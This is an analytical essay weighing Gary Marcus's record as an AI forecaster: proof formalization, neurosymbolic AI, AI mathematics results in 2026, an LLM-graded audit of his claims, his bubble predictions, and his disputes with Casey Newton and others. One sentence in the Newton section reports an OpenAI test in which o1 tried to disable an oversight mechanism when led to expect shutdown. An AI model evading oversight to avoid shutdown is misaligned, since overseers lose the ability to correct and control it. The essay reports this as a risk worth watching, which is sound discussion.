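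Neither project meets the footnote's test, because Axiom chose the texts and people directed the agents. Three people working full time for 24 days would use up the ten person-weeks in the Brundage bet, though 20 papers are far less work than 15,000 pages. Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone must also check that the statement means what the original author meant. But a system that can formalize one of the longest proofs in mathematics could probably soon handle 20 papers built on existing libraries. Marcus's forecast about proofs has very probably failed three years early.

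Lean's involvement doesn't make the forecast correct. The task was to translate human prose into symbols, and AI agents did this while Lean checked the result. Marcus predicted in 2022 that "AI" would be unable to do it, and that term includes neurosymbolic AI.

### Who gets to claim vindication

Marcus can be wrong about what AI will do and still have been right about how it would get there, and he has documents to support him. In a 2018 article that he quoted to Musk, he wrote that researchers need not abandon deep learning but should treat it as "one tool among many". The letter said that the field would have to move past "a heavy dependence on current techniques like deep learning". traeai's *Gary Marcus on Deep Learning* summarizes a post on X in which he complained that people misread him on this. The complaint is fair when critics say that he called deep learning useless.

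His later slogan, that "pure scaling" failed, is narrower than what he said in his 2022 letter. The letter was about the techniques then in use, which he compared to looking up stored answers, a kind of "glorified hash-table-like lookup". He expected trouble with rare events to persist "until there is a real revolution". Reasoning models came from training the same kind of network further, with a different training signal. If that was the revolution, it was much smaller than the letter led readers to expect.

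The forecasts have narrowed in the same way. The 2022 list was about "AI". In a later set of predictions for 2029, preserved in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, Marcus expects "pure LLMs" to still hallucinate and make stupid errors, but says "alternative architectures may do better". A hybrid system that cooked dinner and wrote flawless code could refute the 2022 forecast, but nothing a hybrid does could refute the later ones.

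Marcus's main evidence is Claude Code. After its source code leaked, he pointed to a central file of 3,167 lines, much of it one large IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He wrote that the founders of symbolic AI, such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, would have recognized it at once. He concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." In a post on X, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code.

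These figures show that Claude Code contains a lot of ordinary software, but not how much of its ability comes from that software. Testing that would require running the same code around an older, weaker model, and running the newest model with only a few simple tools. Marcus reported neither comparison. He would have a strong case if the older model did nearly as well as the new one, but if it did much worse, the improvement would come mainly from the network.

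He has also said that neurosymbolic AI is only the first of four steps he set out in 2020, and that the other three will follow "in time", a forecast that can't be proven wrong because it has no date.

An early version of the complaint against Marcus appears in a Hacker News thread on his essay *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*. One commenter mocked the argument that because models do better with Python, and Python is symbolic, Marcus was right all along. Another replied that the essay's point was that leaders in the field had consistently dismissed the need for such tools. The reply has some force, because if those leaders said that networks would need no symbolic help, their own products are now evidence against that claim. Marcus sees the labs' use of these tools as doing what he had urged, and has denied that he regards it as a failure.

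In October 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen objected on X that Marcus was relabelling formal verification, the use of software to check proofs and programs, as symbolic AI. Marcus has some historical support, since one of the first symbolic AI programs, the Logic Theorist of 1956, proved theorems in logic. But the Logic Theorist found its own proofs by applying rules, whereas a language model now does most of the search for proofs. Marcus can fairly call the combination of a language model and the proof checker Lean "neurosymbolic", because Lean descends from symbolic AI, but that doesn't show that symbols supplied the missing intelligence.

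The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen made a different objection, that neural networks using symbolic tools fulfil connectionist ideas. Connectionists hold that thought arises in networks of simple units, with no need for built-in symbols. On this view, a child who does long division on paper has learned to use symbols outside the head, and a network that calls Python or Lean has done something similar. Marcus and Lampinen can agree on every fact about such a system and still each count it as support for his own position.

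How well the network does without its tools would separate them. Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, argued that LLMs "still don't truly understand multiplication", however much data they get. He was discussing a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic records. Getting 70% right would be great for free throws, he wrote, but not for multiplication, where 47,323 × 19,223 is always 909,690,029. He was right that a system that has grasped the rule should not miss so often.

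In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language without Lean. So a network can reason well through long arguments without a symbolic checker, even if it can't multiply as reliably as a calculator. This counts against the view that explicit symbols are essential to reasoning, and it fits Lampinen's account better than Marcus's.

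### The mathematics of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a broad range of new mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) complained that the company had disclosed almost nothing about how it got them. He asked whether the model had written each proof in one go for Lean to check or had gone back and forth with Lean, and how often it had failed. He wrote that the system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or might only be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no generality.

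These were reasonable questions, and the first half of that sentence is a real concession. But if nobody outside OpenAI knows what Lean contributed, he can't count the results as a success for neurosymbolic AI either.

That November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 22 November Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but he gave several reasons not to read it as a sign of AGI. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and as far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. The proof ran to 250,000 pages and had so far yielded no general lessons about how to do mathematics. It also depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds if not thousands of people had built, and medicine and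 business have nothing like it. He compared the result to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess.

Human guidance is the weakest of these reasons. It mattered for the Riemann hypothesis and for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Aaronson credited the Navier–Stokes solution to both people and AI, and noted that it built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. But on 16 October, five weeks before Marcus's post, an internal Claude model had found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT with no human input, according to Anthropic's "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT". The 3-SAT problem asks whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. The new algorithm takes less than exponential time in the worst case, which most researchers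 had believed impossible. Marcus had argued that if AGI had arrived, the Riemann proof would not have needed a mathematician to guide it, but this objection does not apply to the 3-SAT result, a major one that no mathematician guided.

The 3-SAT algorithm is also the best candidate so far for the discovery task in the Brundage bet. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics or computer science, so the judges would have to decide whether "Nobel-caliber" describes the field or the size of the achievement.

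Mathematicians share some of Marcus's unease about proofs that teach nobody anything. When Alpöge and Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that one can check that the answer is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". His complaint is about what people learn from a proof, and we can't infer much from it about how capable the system that found the proof was.

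Marcus is right that few other fields have anything as useful as mathlib. Programming comes closest, since a computer can run and test a program, and AI has improved quickly there too. Both cases fit a forecast he says he made in 2024, that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other domains. But the library is less of a fixed body of human work than he suggests. The Stacks formalization alone runs to about 16 million lines, eight times the size he gave for mathlib, although mathematicians had written the text it formalizes.

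Deep Blue is a poor comparison because it could only play chess. Claude is also the model inside Claude Code, which Marcus calls the biggest advance in AI since the LLM. The specialized parts of the Riemann project were Lean and mathlib, but a general-purpose model worked through the problem with Alpöge.

Two months earlier, Aaronson had described a "neverending shell game" in which people say that of course AI can do whatever it has just done, that nobody ever denied it, and that someone should wake them when it does the next thing. He named no one, and the description only partly fits Marcus, who did not treat the Riemann proof as unremarkable or pretend that everyone had expected it. Aaronson's test is to imagine what one would have made of the news twenty years earlier. For Marcus, it is enough to go back four years, to May 2022, when he put formalizing proofs at the expert end of his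 list and counted it as one of the three successes that would win Musk the bet. In November 2026 he treated mathematics as a special case from which little follows about AI in general.

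## Accuracy, self-citation and influence

Famous examples such as the frogs on the log make up a tiny part of what Marcus has written, and each side can pick the ones that suit it. The blogger Dave Goldblatt used language models to extract every testable claim, 2,218 in all, from the 474 posts that Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. The models then scored each claim against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Goldblatt concluded that Marcus is "more right than wrong" on claims that can be checked, and that his best work is specific and technical.

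### Counting 2,218 claims

Goldblatt used two pipelines. In one, Claude scored all 2,218 claims on its own judgement. In the other, which he treated as a conservative cross-check, ChatGPT sorted the claims into 164 themes and compared them with documents from AI companies. He described the pipelines and gave results for two topics in a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, which frontpage reproduces. The models rated 57% of 120 claims about hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact) as supported, and 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble as contradicted. According to Goldblatt, the evidence most strongly contradicted the claims that deep learning is hitting a wall, and Marcus made more of those claims even as the contradictions accumulated.

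No human checked the verdicts, and several commenters thought this made the audit worthless. One of them, dvt, found that Claude had marked as supported, without a source or reasoning, a claim that partly automated cars were nowhere close to handling real-world complexity. Goldblatt conceded that the only support for any single verdict in the dataset is "Claude said so", and that the dataset is closer to a first draft than a final judgement. He argued that the overall pattern still means something even if individual verdicts are arguable.

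Errors cancel out over many claims only if they are random. If Claude tends to accept familiar criticisms of AI, its errors will all be in the same direction, however many claims it grades. Agreement between Claude and ChatGPT is limited reassurance, because models that learned from much of the same text can share a bias. Goldblatt admitted that he had no clean answer to the problem of using a language model to judge claims about language models, and invited people to spot-check the public data. For a proper check, people could quickly grade a random sample of 200 claims without seeing the models' verdicts, which would let them estimate the share supported to within about seven percentage points.

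Human graders would still have to decide what to count. A commenter called cortesi listed some of the "supported" claims, including "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." Nobody disputes this, but it counts as much as a forecast that an industry will collapse. By Goldblatt's figures, Marcus made about 68 supported claims about hallucination and about 26 contradicted ones about the bubble. A reader who acted on these claims could lose far more from one of the 26 than he gained from all 68. Another commenter suggested discounting a true claim when Marcus uses it to support a false one. Goldblatt accepted much of this criticism and called Marcus's overall accuracy "a distraction".

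### The bubble forecasts

Marcus had predicted a crash by the end of 2024, but one commenter found it hard to believe that he had ever predicted one by early 2026.

His first warning, in an August 2023 essay, was cautious. In the copy published in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that OpenAI could struggle to live up to its $29 billion valuation. He added that smaller competitors "might well eventually collapse" if they took in only tens or hundreds of millions of dollars year after year, and that shares in Microsoft and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, might fall, but he did not say when any of this would happen.

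A year later he gave a date. In *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent*, Marcus wrote that he had just predicted a 2025 collapse in an essay for WIRED and now wished he hadn't, because the collapse was "days or weeks from now, not months". Later in the piece he wrote that it was "likely before the end of the calendar year". He meant that investors might stop paying for the technology at the same rate and that some companies might fold, not that the technology would disappear. The year ended without a collapse, and by that November he had already gone back to an undated prediction, quoted by Mind Matters, that the bubble "may burst quickly" once people realized that no company had a lasting advantage.

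AI stocks did fall hard in November 2026. Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reported a "wipeout" on 5 November among companies tied to data centers. Marcus (2026) put the size of that day's loss in his title, *The markets dropped $2.5 trillion yesterday. What happens next?* On 20 November the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.28%, and Nvidia closed more than 40% below its October peak, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). Associated Press' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) noted that the fall left the Nasdaq down for the year, though AI stocks had also produced the year's big gains. ABC News' *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%* (2026) reported that Nvidia was down another 7% on the morning of 25 November.

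On 13 November, early in the month's stock slide, Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, wrote that the falls in Nvidia, Oracle and the data-center company CoreWeave "sure look like a bubble popping to me". Three days later, Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man*, said it looked like game over for the current bubble. The economist Dean Baker also thought the bubble was deflating fast, although he thought the stocks might partly recover. Baker (2026), in *The AI Bubble*, argued that the sooner it burst, the less damage it would do.

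Marcus was right that AI companies would struggle to make a profit. OpenAI had about $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's "OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen" (November 2026). Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter but had an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

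He was badly wrong about revenue. In 2023 he worried about companies that might take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Anthropic took in $17 billion in a single quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter" (November 2026). On 13 November Marcus wrote that Anthropic would be lucky to go public at $1.5 trillion, down from the $2 trillion it had hoped for. He had doubted OpenAI's $29 billion valuation in 2023. He also expected Anthropic's shares to be hard to sell in a crash. They began trading on 19 November anyway, rose on the first day and lost much of the gain on the second.

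The cause of the fall is less clear than its size. Marcus had long argued that unreliable products and price wars would make investors lose faith. In November 2026 investors were also reacting to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to reports that US regulators were examining Nvidia's accounts, and to long-term interest rates of about 5%. Marcus gave great weight to the resignation because he expected Nvidia under an interim chief to stop financing its own customers. Huang was back in the job on 23 November. None of this refutes Marcus's account, since a small shock can bring down a market with weak foundations, but the fall doesn't confirm it either.

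It is also unclear how much credit an undated warning deserves. If technology stocks had a one in four chance of a severe fall in any year (an invented figure), someone who predicted one in August 2023 without giving a date would have had a 58% chance of being right within three years (1 − 0.75³), even knowing nothing about AI. The August 2024 forecast was much riskier, and it failed.

### Citing himself

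Marcus often reminds readers of what he got right. The subtitle of the August 2024 post was "An update from the person who first called the bubble". Before giving his reasons, he listed four "bona fides", including seven predictions about GPT-4, "essentially all" of which he said had proven correct, and seven about 2024, all of which he said had "held firm". In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, he wrote of the hope that scaling would lead to general intelligence, "I said it would never work. It didn't." *OpenAI’s Waterloo?* reported that "Gary Marcus was right" memes were everywhere. In *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, he quoted the investor Josh Wolfe, who had written that Apple's researchers "GaryMarcus'd" the reasoning of language models.

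The critics who complain about this are mostly pseudonymous. *On Gary Marcus*, a post on the blog neonvagabond.xyz, accuses him of writing the same opinion piece for 30 years and of taking the field's neglect of neurosymbolic AI as a personal insult. Its writer agrees with most of his criticisms of language models and keeps him on a list of recommended blogs. The post also says he has built none of what he recommends. This overlooks the machine-learning company he sold to Uber, though that company did not produce a working neurosymbolic AI.

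In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, the journalist Casey Newton wrote that Marcus emails people who write about scaling hitting a wall without citing his earlier predictions, adding, "At least, he did to me."

Marcus's defence is that powerful people mocked him for saying these things, which is easy to confirm. In Fortune (2025) he quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, joking that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asking for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". He has said that the ridicule brought him hate mail and nearly ended his career. It's natural for someone in that position to keep dated records, and they are useful to everyone else. Goldblatt could audit Marcus only because Marcus leaves a large public archive, including the posts that look bad.

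Marcus is selective about which of his past predictions he cites. In December 2024, in his second reply to Newton, he published a list of his correct warnings going back to 1998. It included all seven of his economic predictions from that March, which had "held strong", but not his August forecast of a collapse by the end of the year, which had less than three weeks left to run. In November 2026 he did admit that valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". In the same post, though, he wrote that he had always seen the timing as a matter of psychology and "couldn't really say" when the world would catch on, although in August 2024 he had said days or weeks.

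He has admitted other mistakes. In the December list he conceded, in brackets, that machines had beaten Winograd schemas sooner than he expected. The schemas are sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. In early 2025 Marcus granted that he had not anticipated in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" how well OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, might work. He added that the essay was "bang on" in most other respects.

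Even with an honest list, people could disagree about what counts as a hit. The first of the four bona fides was a 2012 New Yorker article in which Marcus said that deep learning had trouble with reasoning and abstraction. In 2022, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel quoted the same article in The Intrinsic Perspective's *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs*, as a list of predictions that had all turned out wrong. Marcus had written in the article that such systems lacked ways of representing causes and were "likely to face challenges" with ideas such as "sibling". Hoel counted this as a miss because the new models could do these things at all, while Marcus counted it as a hit because they still did them unreliably. "Likely to face challenges" is too vague to settle the disagreement, and a forecaster who wants credit for such a prediction should say when making it how often the machine has to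 fail.

### The quarrel with Casey Newton

Newton's essay, published on 5 December 2024, was mainly about whether skeptics like Marcus do harm. He divided AI's critics into two camps. Outsiders, who post on social networks and in newsletters, think "AI is fake and sucks". People closer to the work think it is real and dangerous, and Newton sided with them. He cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025, and uses such as detecting tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice.

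Newton called skepticism a comfort because it lets people believe that AI will soon go away, and a phony one because the systems keep improving. Skeptics were "staring at the floor", cataloguing what AI did badly, while the people building it made it more capable. He worried about what skeptics would miss, such as a test, reported by OpenAI, in which its o1 model tried to switch off an oversight mechanism 5% of the time when led to believe that it would be shut down. He acknowledged that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but thought that his arguments lent academic credibility to people who do.

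Marcus partly agreed with this in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He wrote that if there was even a 5% chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns, the world should start preparing immediately, and he called for a global treaty. He denied thinking that AGI might never come or that language models would vanish, and said he had told Newton so by email the day before. He also rejected the choice between calling AI fake and calling it dangerous, arguing that a stupid AI can still write propaganda and that the armed forces can still use one to pick targets.

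Judged by his stated views, Marcus has the stronger case, because asking for a treaty over a 5% risk is not telling people to relax. But four months earlier he had told his subscribers that the money was about to run out, and a reader who believed him had little reason to hurry over a treaty. Newton quoted two milder forecasts of the same kind but did not name anyone who had been reassured by them.

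Newton answered his critics in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate* and stood by his division into two camps. Marcus replied in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* that skeptics had never denied the rapid progress up to 2022. They were saying that gains had since become smaller, not that they had stopped. As evidence he cited Google's new Gemini 2, whose score on the LiveBench benchmark had risen from 34.3 to 35.1. He also objected that Newton's tone was disrespectful, and called him a fan boy.

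The distinction is fair, but the evidence was weak, because a small gain on one benchmark between two models is a poor basis for predicting the next year. Gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad came only seven months later. Reasoning models earned them, so Marcus can say that pure scaling had slowed as he predicted. But Newton's readers wanted to know whether AI would keep getting more capable, and Newton was the better guide to that.

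In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, granted that skeptics can look as if they keep saying that AI can do text but not images, then images but not video, without ever admitting how fast it is moving. But he agreed with Marcus about scaling, because OpenAI's next big model was late and the company was now promoting o1. He also thought that forecasters with more power deserve less leeway. When Altman promises that AI will "solve all of physics", the promise helps him raise money, and he keeps the money if it fails. Marcus has nothing like that power. This is a good reason to check Altman's forecasts first, though it doesn't make Marcus's any more accurate.

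In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Riley (2024) challenged Newton's two camps by sorting skeptics into many more groups, including cognitive scientists, linguists, teachers, artists and opponents of big technology companies. Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, disclosed that Marcus is a friend and placed him in several of the groups. Riley reported that when he pressed Newton to name other members of the "fake and sucks" camp, Newton named only the writer Ed Zitron and the site Pivot to AI. That supports Marcus's complaint that Newton had treated one man as a whole movement.

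### Visibility and effect

Hoel had made a similar charge two years before Newton, and took it further. He argued that critics judge AI by whether it thinks like a human, a standard that no machine can meet because nobody knows how the human mind works. When a machine does something new, the critic can always say that it didn't do it the way a human would. Hoel wrote that AI's critics therefore end up serving the AIs, because the public puts off taking the technology seriously while companies go on building it.

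Hoel was right that a single silly answer reveals less about a language model than it would about a person. Marcus had shown DALL-E 2 failing to draw a horse riding an astronaut, and Hoel got the picture by asking instead for a horse on an astronaut's shoulders. But Hoel's conclusion is about what the public and governments do, and he offered no evidence on that. The charge of shielding AI companies also fits Marcus poorly, because he has spent years asking governments to regulate them.

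Neither charge matters much unless many people believe Marcus. He is certainly well known. Goldblatt's figure of 123,000 subscribers dates from early 2026, while an undated profile, *Gary Marcus*, gives 103,000. According to a later AFP profile, he sat beside Altman at a 2023 Senate hearing where both men urged politicians to consider regulation. AFP also noted that Altman has since dropped his calls for caution.

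The press has featured him regularly since. In *‘It’s almost tragic’*, Lichtenberg (2025) wrote for Fortune that the backlash against AI was validating what Marcus had been saying for years. Fortune's author page, *Gary Marcus*, lists his own articles on why AI won't take your job yet (April 2026) and, with two co-authors, on the lack of a good test for 1,200 American AI bills (May 2026). That June, Fortune (2026) reported his warning that the chips in new data centers would lose value as better ones came out. His PBS interview followed in September, and on 12 November he was live on CNBC when news broke that a data-center company was in trouble.

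Marcus may not be the most visible AI skeptic, however. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu chose to audit Zitron because he was "the most widely cited AI skeptic I've seen".

All of this measures attention. No one seems to have measured whether Marcus has changed public opinion or a law, and the limited indirect evidence suggests a modest effect. Investors did not take his advice. Fortune expected the largest technology companies to spend over $700 billion in 2026, three years after his first warning about a bubble. The journalist Max Read, writing in early 2025, saw opinion online shifting back in AI's favor, largely because the products had become more reliable and more people had found uses for them at work. If he is right, people were judging AI mostly by using it, and neither Marcus's lists of failures nor Newton's list of successes had much influence on them.
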